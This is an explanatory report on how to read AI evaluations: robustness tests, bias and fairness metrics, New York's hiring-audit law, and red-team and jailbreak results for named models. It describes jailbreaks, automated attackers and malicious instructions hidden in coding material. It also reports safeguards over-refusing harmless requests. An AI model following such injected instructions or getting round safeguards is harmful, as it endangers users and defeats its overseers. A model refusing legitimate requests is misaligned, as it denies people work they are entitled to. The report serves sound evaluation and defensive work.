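On the first benchmark, which covers work in banking, consulting and law, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score, 88.0, but fell to 47.0. GPT-5.6 Sol fell only from 85.5 to 80.6. Kimi-K3 fell even less, from 40.0 to 39.0, but still finished below DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A developer that reported only the relative loss would make Kimi-K3 look like the best choice, so readers need both scores.

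With 25 tasks and one run of each version, small differences between models could easily be due to chance. The rankings also changed from one benchmark to the other, so a buyer can't assume that an agent that copes well with disrupted legal work will cope well with disrupted hospital work.

Xu and colleagues read 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the original task but failed on an altered one. In 27 of them, the model's output never mentioned that anything might be wrong. A hospital couldn't rely on such an agent to warn staff that it had received faulty information.

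### A declared operating range

One objection to stress testing is that no system would ever be ready if it had to pass every conceivable test. After a developer tests a system with typing errors, missing results and broken tools, a critic can always think of something else to test.

The usual approach is to declare in advance the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Engineers call these conditions the **operational design domain**, and makers of self-driving cars use it to specify things like roads and weather. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending it to AI systems generally. She argued that a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for its risks to be tractable to evaluate without one.

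A triage assistant's range might be adult patients, notes in English or Spanish, a nurse entering the information, and up to 60 arrivals an hour. The developer then has to test Spanish notes and 60 arrivals an hour, but needn't test children or blurred X-rays. To pass a test inside the range, the assistant should triage the patient correctly. Stress tests can still go outside the range, where the assistant passes if it detects that it can't triage correctly and hands the patient to a nurse.

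This reply works well for a product with a definite job, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Ten conditions with three levels each make 59,049 combinations (3^10). Xu and colleagues changed only one disturbance at a time and left combinations to future work. Whoever writes the range may also overlook something. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that experts traditionally write it by hand early in development, and proposes deriving it from data instead, though past data won't contain conditions that haven't happened yet.

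A developer could also declare a narrow range to avoid difficult tests, but it would lose sales, since a hospital that treats children won't buy an assistant that excludes them. The product must also enforce its declared range, in this case by detecting a child's record and refusing to triage it. The developer of a general chatbot can't control its use so tightly, but can declare ranges for particular uses, such as answering questions about medicines, and state plainly that other uses are untested. The robustness metrics that the AI Act will require for high-risk systems also need a declared range, because they will be hard to judge without one.

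### Averages and worst cases

The mix of test cases can change the result even within a declared range. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy would be 94% on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a test with 900 dogs and 100 cats. At Germany's actual ratio of dogs to cats, its accuracy would be 90.7%. Wiesbrock concludes that test cases must cover the whole range and match how often each condition occurs.

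A sample that matches real frequencies will contain very few rare cases, however. If a dangerous condition affects 1% of patients, 1,000 representative cases will include only about ten. A better approach is to test extra cases of the rare condition, report them separately, and weight the results by frequency to get the average. Here is an invented example for the triage assistant:

| Condition | Share of arrivals | Cases tested | Correct |
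|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 90% | 500 | 92% |
| Typing errors in the notes | 7% | 200 | 90% |
| Some laboratory results missing | 3% | 200 | 60% |

The assistant's accuracy is about 91% when each condition is weighted by how often it occurs in practice. Pooling all 900 cases gives 84%, but that figure depends on how many cases of each condition the tester chose to include. Accuracy is lowest, at 60%, when results are missing, which can't be seen from either average. If the hospital has 100,000 arrivals a year, 3,000 patients will have missing results and the assistant will get about 1,200 of them wrong. The hospital might still use the assistant, but it should have a nurse triage all patients with missing results.

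The severity of failures also needs separate treatment. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average score.

Worst-case figures can mislead when each condition has few cases. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 70% under each of 12 conditions, and the tester uses 25 separate cases for each. The lowest of the 12 scores will typically be around 55% just by chance. The developer should report the number of cases for each condition and retest the worst one with new cases before drawing conclusions from it.

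A developer should also say who chose the test conditions and whether they chose them before seeing any results. Otherwise, it could publish results only for the conditions the system handled well. If a test injects faults, the developer should report how often they occurred. In 118 of Kaynar and colleagues' 2,100 runs, the agent never made the tool call that would have triggered the fault, so those runs did not test recovery.

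Finally, the developer should list the conditions inside the declared range that it didn't test. If it reports that it never tested the triage assistant with Spanish notes or at 60 arrivals an hour, the hospital can run those tests itself, or use the assistant only with English notes and on quieter shifts until someone does.

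## Bias tests and results by group

The triage assistant's accuracy fell to 60% for patients with missing laboratory results, but this barely lowered its average accuracy. An average can also hide low accuracy for a particular group of people. Suppose 90% of arriving patients speak English at home, and an assistant is right for 98% of them and 68% of everyone else. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%. A hospital that saw only the average would not know that the assistant is wrong for nearly a third of the smaller group.

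Disaggregated results, which the original model card proposal called for, solve this by giving a figure for each group. Intersectional results combine characteristics, such as sex and skin color. The classic example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Face++'s software misclassified 0.7% of darker-skinned men, 6.0% of lighter-skinned women and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. IBM's and Microsoft's software also did worst on darker-skinned women.

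Splitting results by combinations of groups can leave too few cases in each. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and three languages make 120 combinations, so a test with 1,000 cases would have about eight for each. Even with 50 cases, a score of 68% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 81%. A developer should therefore decide in advance which combinations matter most and collect extra cases for those, as with rare conditions.

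### The impact ratio

For systems that select people, such as job applicants to interview, the **impact ratio** is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a hiring tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule is not the legal test for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, described it as "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025).

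The rule ignores sample size. The ratio is 0.6 whether the rates are 3 in 10 and 5 in 10 or 30 in 100 and 50 in 100, but chance could easily produce the first difference and would rarely produce the second. The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. If a tool advances 98% of one group and 90% of another, the impact ratio is 0.92, which passes easily, yet the tool rejects the second group five times as often. If a report gives the raw counts, readers can calculate both how likely the difference is to arise by chance and how the rejection rates compare.

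### Why fairness measures conflict

An impact ratio doesn't show whether the system's decisions were right. To check this, a tester can compare what share of true cases the system catches in each group, how often it raises false alarms, and how often its alarms are correct. These three measures usually can't all be equal across groups, though it seems reasonable to want that.

Suppose a triage assistant flags urgent patients, and urgent cases are twice as common among older patients:

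| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases | 200 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Urgent cases flagged | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Non-urgent patients flagged | 80 of 800 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 47% |
| Share of all patients flagged | 24% | 17% |

The assistant makes each kind of error at the same rate in both groups. But more than half its flags on younger patients are wrong, and the impact ratio is 0.71, which fails the four-fifths rule. To make the flags equally reliable for both groups while still catching 80% of urgent cases, the developer would have to cut the false alarms among younger patients from 90 to 40. That would lower their false-alarm rate to 4.4%, while the rate for older patients would remain 10%.

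Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017):

false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

If the share of cases that are truly urgent differs between two groups, then the share of flags that are correct, the share of urgent cases the system flags, and the false-alarm rate cannot all be equal across the groups unless the system raises no false alarms. A better model shrinks the gaps, but the three rates still can't all be equal while it raises any false alarms.

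The developer therefore has to choose a measure, and should base the choice on the harm that biased results could cause. In triage, the most important comparison is the share of each group's urgent cases that the system catches, because a missed emergency can kill. In hiring, there is a stronger case for comparing selection rates, since an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, and its past ratings of staff may themselves be biased. The developer should report which measure it used and why. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether it calculated several measures and published only the most flattering one.

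### Testing language models for bias

A chatbot mostly writes text and doesn't select anyone, so it needs other tests. The best-known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. Each item describes two people and asks a multiple-choice question about them. One describes a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a taxi by phone, then asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't reveal this, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Another version adds a fact that answers the question, sometimes contradicting the stereotype.

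For the ambiguous questions, the bias score is (1 − accuracy) × (2b − 1), where b is the share of the model's guesses (answers naming a person) that fit the stereotype. Suppose a model correctly declines to guess on 950 of 1,000 questions, and 40 of its 50 guesses fit the stereotype. Its score is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, or 3%. The score is low because the model rarely guesses, but when it does, it follows the stereotype four times out of five. That would matter a lot in a product that required it to choose. Developers should publish the accuracy and b separately.

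Developers' reports vary a good deal in how they cover bias, as examples from 2024 and 2025 in *Position* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) show. OpenAI's GPT-5 report mentions a BBQ test, and Mistral's report on Mixtral gives results on BBQ and one other bias benchmark. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro puts more emphasis on safety and review processes, and DeepSeek's report on its third model has little or no explicit discussion of bias. Even when developers give scores, they often leave out the details readers need to compare them.

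A good BBQ score is also weak evidence about most real uses. The test covers stereotypes documented in the United States, using short English passages and three-choice questions. It doesn't test whether a model ranks job applications fairly or gives worse medical advice to people who write in imperfect English. The questions have been public since 2022, so models may have learned them in training.

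Paired prompts can get closer to real use. The tester writes the same request twice and changes only a cue to the person's identity, such as describing the same chest pain in a man of 55 and a woman of 55. As in a regression test, the tester has to run each version several times. Names are a poor cue because they can suggest class, age or religion as well as sex. In medicine, the two versions sometimes have different correct answers. Sudden abdominal pain in a woman of 30 could be a complication of pregnancy, so the tester needs to know the right answer for each version and can't just check that the two answers match.

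Bias tests should also count refusals. Vladimirova and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Khorramrouz and Levy, which found that models' safeguards refused requests at different rates depending on the gender, nationality or religion involved. If a model refuses 2 of 100 requests about one group and 20 of 100 about another, and its remaining answers are equally good, a tester who discards refusals as missing data will report no difference between the groups.

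### Fairness Cards

Vladimirova and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo also tested how much the prompt matters. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Chinese model, to write about workers in four occupations, varying whether the worker was male or female and Christian or Muslim. The requests took four forms: a description of a job applicant, the continuation of a story, notes on a workplace incident, and a personnel memo. With rewordings, repeated runs and two randomness settings, the design gives 3,200 outputs.

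The groups differed by at most six percentage points on any measure when results were averaged over all four forms. But for every group, the model used stereotyped words in more than 5% of story continuations and less than 5% of memos. An auditor would have flagged the model after testing only stories but cleared it after testing only memos.

The experiment is good evidence that a bias score is hard to interpret without its prompts. It is weaker evidence of unequal treatment, because the story prompts put all four groups above the threshold, and stories may leave more room for stereotyped words than memos do. The experiment also covers only one small model, and larger models' scores may vary less.

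The proposed remedy is a Fairness Card, a short record of how the developer ran its bias tests. It would include:

- the kinds of prompt, their rewordings, and how the developer chose and weighted them;
- the randomness settings, the number of outputs per prompt, and the uncertainty;
- the groups and combinations of groups, with a minimum number of cases for each;
- how the developer defined and counted refusals, with a rate for each group;
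- how it built any paired prompts, and how it dealt with cues such as names;
- who or what scored the outputs, and the thresholds they used;
- whether it tested the bare model or the product, with its filters and standing instructions.

The card should also cover trade-offs, such as a change that reduces stereotyped text but increases refusals. Like STREAM, it covers only reporting, so a developer could fill in every line and still test only memos. But readers would at least see that the developer had tested only memos, and could run the tests with stories themselves. Vladimirova and colleagues say they would see less need for a standard like this if large studies found that conclusions about fairness stayed stable across prompts, scoring methods and treatments of refusals.

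### What happened when New York required bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audit gives impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

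Later that year, 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight is therefore exempt, even if another company using the same software is not, and outsiders can't easily check how much weight the score gets. Of the 26 employers who replied to the researchers, 23 said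 the law did not apply to them. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. A low impact ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, and the suit could cost far more than the fine for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Of the 386 ratios in the posted audits, only nine were below 0.8.

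Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, every one they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with only 2.3% of the earlier 386 ratios being that low, because each audit contains many ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, about 30 per report. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are spread randomly across audits, about half of all audits with 30 ratios will contain at least one (1 − 0.977^30). Neither figure shows how many hiring tools discriminate, since small groups produce some low ratios by chance and the worst audits may never have been published.

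Missing data seriously weakened the audits. In 83% of them, some applicants' sex or race was missing, and in several, far more applicants had missing data than complete data. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the ratios. If a tool advanced 40 of 100 women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. But if another 50 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the true rate for women could be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150, and the ratio from 0.53 to 1.2. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. On the milder assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share was 28%.

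Some audits used invented test data, which the law allows when there isn't enough real data. At least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, even if the tool is biased. Employers can also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so an audit may include few or none of the employer's own applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that an auditor can leave out data from particular periods, as long as it discloses this.

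For tools that give scores, the law requires audits to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, although an employer may interview only the top tenth. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 46% of the lower-scoring group and 54% of the higher-scoring group score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. The ratio falls to about 0.70 when comparing the shares of each group that reach the top tenth of all applicants. The tool would therefore meet the four-fifths rule in the published audit but not when the employer interviews only the top tenth.

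The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

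All 32 companies had published something, so the review could not have found an employer that used a tool and published nothing. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding such employers without a complaint. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. The second reason is weak, because the city had looked only at employers that published, and most phone complaints were probably misdirected.

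Enforcement may be getting stricter. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive action from DCWP under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. But more inspectors wouldn't fix the law's narrow scope. If the law covered every tool that scores candidates, it would depend much less on employers' accounts of how they use the scores. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the enforcing agency run a public archive of audits, which would stop employers from quietly replacing an old audit with a more favorable one.

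### The US rule on predictive tools in health records

Since January 2025, companies that sell certified health-records software have had to disclose 31 facts, or "source attributes", about any predictive tool that comes with it, such as a sepsis alarm. The federal government has decided to end this requirement. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main attributes, including who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, and how the developer validated it. They also include measures of the tool's validity and fairness. With this information, a hospital considering Epic's first sepsis model could have asked why the developer had tested it against billing codes.

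In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program, finalized a rule called HTI-5 that removes the requirement. The rule also removes developers' duty to manage the tools' risks (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The old requirement still applies until the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*).

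ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information, that compliance discouraged investment, and that safety was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. The first point is probably true, but it matters little because clinicians were never the main readers. Most public comments on the change opposed it, and some pointed out that the people who need the information are those who buy the tools and check their safety. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

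ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes, but it removed only 14 in response to objections. It still removed the requirement to disclose facts about predictive tools. From 28 December, a hospital that wants a vendor's accuracy figures by age, sex or language will have to require them in the purchase contract, and should ask for new figures with every update.

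## Red-team results and tests of safeguards

Red-teamers try to make a system fail, whereas benchmarks, robustness tests and bias tests are designed on the assumption that nobody is trying to. Developers mostly use red-teamers to test safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

One working attack proves that a safeguard can fail, and anyone with the transcript can check it. A failed search for attacks is much weaker evidence that a safeguard works, because nobody has a list of all possible attacks. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had governments, outside firms and its own staff attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic said that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are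 Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that within weeks of the release, a jailbreak technique had led the US government to impose export controls. Anthropic's statement may still have been true, since a technique can be serious without being universal, but it did not mean that the safeguards were secure.

### Experts, crowds and programs

Experts can tell whether an answer is dangerous. A virologist knows whether laboratory instructions would work, whereas an untrained tester might count confident nonsense as a success. But experts are expensive, so developers usually get little time from each. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outside experts for GPT-5, according to The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026). That averages about 12 hours each, enough to try many known ideas but much less than the weeks a determined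 attacker might spend on a single idea.

Public contests and bug bounties, which pay people for the failures they find, draw crowds with a wider range of ideas, but developers know less about who took part and how hard they tried. SC Media reports that a public bounty on Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks, but no universal one. That averages one attempt every 36 seconds, so most attempts were probably brief or automated. If a bounty pays only for universal jailbreaks, people who find narrower ones have little reason to report them.

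In automated red-teaming, another AI model writes the attacks. This costs little and is easy to repeat, so it works well for comparing versions. Anthropic's automated attacker gets up to 400 turns and can return to an earlier point when the safeguards block it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against the older Claude Opus 4.8, on tasks that Anthropic called mostly simple.

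Automated red-team scores can overstate how well a new model resists attack. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of hostile prompts that its attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, and Astra refused 97.3%. Some of that gap exists because the prompts were chosen to beat Sol's generation, and an attacker working on Astra would look for different ones. OpenAI also trains its models against automated attackers, so it took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, but it reports one score for both halves. Separate scores would show how much of the improvement carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

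### What a number of attempts can establish

As with repeated attempts at a benchmark question, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts, each with probability p, is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts will probably fail at least once against someone who makes 100. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

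Anthropic responded to the jailbreak behind the export controls with a new classifier, which Poireault reports blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If as many as 1% of attempts still got through, an attacker could expect to succeed within about 100 attempts, unless another safeguard stopped them first. OpenAI, for example, reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger its monitors and can ban them.

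If all n attempts in a test fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. It follows from the chance of seeing no success in n attempts, which is (1 − p)^n if the true success rate is p. For 300 attempts, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 failures in a row are still compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

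The security firm 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts to Fable 5.1 and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be about 0.045%. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 1,550 attempts.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but real ones often aren't. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* gives Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 that hide malicious instructions in coding material. The success rate was 0.7% with one attempt and 17.5% with 200. If the attempts had been independent, the rate with 200 would have been about 75%. The figures would fit if the attacks worked 4% of the time in 17.5% of the scenarios and never in the others. A company whose use resembled the vulnerable scenarios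 would then almost certainly suffer a successful attack within 200 attempts, despite the average single-attempt rate of 0.7%.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who learns from each failure. Testing 300 rewordings of one attack idea provides poor evidence about a different idea, so the rule of three gives an upper bound only on the success rate of attacks like those the testers tried. Developers should report the success rate after different numbers of attempts, and how many distinct scenarios and methods those attempts covered. They should also define an attempt, since it can mean one message or a 400-turn conversation.

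### What counts as a success

An exploit is a program or input that uses a software flaw to break into or damage a system. Trajectory Labs, a firm Anthropic hired, spent roughly 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce exploits for publicly known flaws. It sent over 6,500 requests and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

It did report 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed the individual requests Fable 5.1 had answered. But four of these sessions ended with a working exploit, which the testers completed with the help of a second, less capable model. The number of successes is therefore zero under Anthropic's definition and four under a definition based on what the attacker ended up with.

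Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 gave the testers little extra help. Anthropic could test this by giving a weaker model the same tasks alone and publishing its results next to these.

People also disagree about whether a claimed jailbreak counts as one. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Fable 5's safeguards send some queries to Claude Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains, so a tester has to check which model answered.

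A count of jailbreaks also gives a trivial failure the same weight as a catastrophic one. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with five levels, from informational to critical. Reviewers score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it gets the lowest level whatever its other scores.

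Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would add nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is a reasonable way to measure the extra harm a jailbreak makes possible now. But as developers release more capable models, the ordinary tools available to attackers improve, and the same jailbreak gets a milder rating even though nobody has fixed it. McCaslin and colleagues warned of this ratcheting. A severity rating should therefore come with its date, the separate scores and the tools the reviewer used for comparison.

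### Results with and without safeguards

Safeguards can change which of two models looks safer. When Anthropic tested the models on harmful requests with no standing instructions, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 96.34% of the time. With the instructions used on Anthropic's consumer website, Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% and Opus 5 scored 98.54%. The first pair of figures is more relevant to a company building its own product on the bare model, and the second to a user of the website. Neither test included the monitoring that Anthropic adds in real use.

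Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should always publish both kinds of result. A test without safeguards estimates the harm an attacker could do after getting round them, or after stealing the model. A test with safeguards estimates how hard it is to get that far. Together, the two results lead to different decisions:

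| | Safeguarded model refuses reliably | Safeguarded model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Release is probably safe | Release may be safe, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| **Dangerous ability found** | Restricted access may be safe if the developer also protects the model from theft and tampering | The developer should not release the model until it has stronger safeguards |

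Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models from 2024. They estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that models rarely refused, then measured compliance on 39 openly dangerous ones. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both had an estimated ability of 70–75%, but GPT-4o complied with about half the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. If an ability of 60% is considered dangerous, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 could have been safe with restricted access. The compliance rates are rough because they come from only 39 questions, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

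They also found that developers rarely published results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1, but Anthropic reported results mainly from a version that seldom refused, and Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only from the safeguarded model. Meta published one sentence about its chemical, biological and nuclear testing for Llama 3.1, which didn't make clear which version it had tested.

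One objection is that a single good result can be enough, since refusals hardly matter if a model can't help with a weapon. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal rate still shows whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable successor. That is a good reason to run the test, but it doesn't make the present model less safe to release. The objection is much weaker when a developer relies on refusals alone, because testers keep finding ways around them and the public needs to know what the model can do without them. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under its standard safeguards and 92% under a program that relaxes them for vetted security workers.

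Another objection is cost. Developers often train refusals in with everything else, so they may have to build a separate version without them. This could be a real burden for a small company, but not much of one for OpenAI or Anthropic, which both used such versions in their September 2026 tests.

The objection about misuse is more serious. A model that refuses nothing is an attractive target for thieves, and detailed results could show attackers what they would gain by breaking the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues answer that developers can restrict access to such models, tell the public only whether a model crossed a set threshold, and give the details to government institutes in confidence. This is a sensible compromise, but a model just below the threshold and one far below it would get the same public result.

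Tests of safeguards should include harmless requests too, as China's standard requires. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra's safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm the extra refusals prevent and how much legitimate research they obstruct.

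### What system cards disclose

Developers choose their own measures, so results from different cards often can't be compared. VentureBeat set several results from 2025 side by side, but the attacks and scoring differed each time, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. Anthropic reported stopping 96% of malicious instructions hidden in material its model read while using tools, or 99.4% with added safeguards. OpenAI scored its o3 and o4-mini models on whether they put system instructions above conflicting developer instructions, and reported 0.86. Fujitsu found that about 20% of its own attacks worked on GPT-5.

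Two cards from September 2026 give more detail. The table compares their sections on jailbreak testing:

| What a reader needs | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' skill | Three named security firms and an in-house automated attacker | Four unnamed firms with experience of OpenAI's safeguards, and in-house automated attackers |
| Time | About 74 hours for one firm | No hours for human testers; 200,000 GPU-hours for part of the automated work |
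| Access | In-house attacker can see when it is blocked | Firms can see which safeguard blocked them; in-house attackers can also see the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies |
| Incentives | Contracted firms; payment terms not stated | Firms rehired over several launches; payment terms not stated |
| Attempts | Over 6,500 and over 6,700 requests from two firms | Not stated for the four firms |
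| Definition of success | For one firm, a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone | Forbidden help from a model that keeps its ability to do the task |
| Severity | Four-part scale; no critical jailbreak found | Forbidden help gained and ability lost |
| Failures found | 11 candidate breaks and two useful answers to dual-use questions | None by the firms that met the criteria; an unstated number by automated searches |
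| Fixes and retests | None described for these findings | Fixes made and testing continuing, but no retest results |

Astra's testers had unusually good access, so their failure to find a qualifying jailbreak is stronger evidence that the safeguards work. But without their hours or number of attempts, readers can't tell how extensively they searched. The figure of 200,000 GPU-hours doesn't show this, because it measures the computing power the tested model used rather than the variety of attacks. Anthropic gives more detail about what its testers tried and found, so readers have enough information to disagree with its verdict on the 11 candidate breaks.

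The amount of effort spent on red-teaming doesn't show what the testers found. A developer that reports only that "more than 400 experts spent 5,000 hours" could have found no problems or hundreds. The statement "One firm spent 74 hours, got no working exploit from the model alone, and reported 11 candidate breaks" gives findings, though the work took about a seventieth of the time.

Developers should report fixes in the same detail. After fixing a jailbreak, a developer should rerun the original attack, try variations on it, and check whether the fix has made the system refuse more harmless requests. OpenAI reported its reruns of old jailbreaks. It should also publish how many new ones its automated searches found, how serious they were, and how often each still works after the fix.

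## Dangerous-capability tests and human uplift trials

Red-teamers find out how easily someone can get past a model's safeguards, while dangerous-capability tests measure how much the model could then help that person cause severe harm. Biological weapons get particular attention, partly because a virus could spread far beyond its first target. By July 2025, every published safety framework from a leading developer mentioned this risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

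Developers can't test for the harm directly, because that would mean asking people to build a weapon. They use substitutes ranging from quizzes to experiments in a real laboratory.

### From quizzes to laboratories

Knowledge tests are the cheapest substitute for human uplift trials. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test shows a model an image and several statements about a virology problem, and the model must pick every true statement and no false ones. Expert virologists average 22.1%, and by 2025 the leading model did better than 94% of them, even in their own specialties (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk had rapidly become saturated, with models scoring near the maximum.

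Simulated tasks also test planning, because the model has to complete a series of steps using software tools, and one bad step can spoil the rest. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes an example in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design a way to check the results. These tasks take more work to build than quizzes and still leave out people and physical materials, so problems such as a contaminated cell culture occur only if a programmer included them.

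In planning trials, volunteers write a plan with or without a model's help, and experts grade it. This shows whether a novice can get useful answers out of the model, which a quiz written by experts can't. Laboratory trials also involve equipment, mistakes and tacit knowledge (skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy). An automated quiz needs no participants, whereas the largest public laboratory trial took about 22,600 hours of participants' time.

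### What a score can rule in or out

Failing an easy test is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, provided that the testers tried hard to get its best performance. A developer can therefore save money by starting with easy tests, such as quizzes, and paying for laboratory trials only if the model passes.

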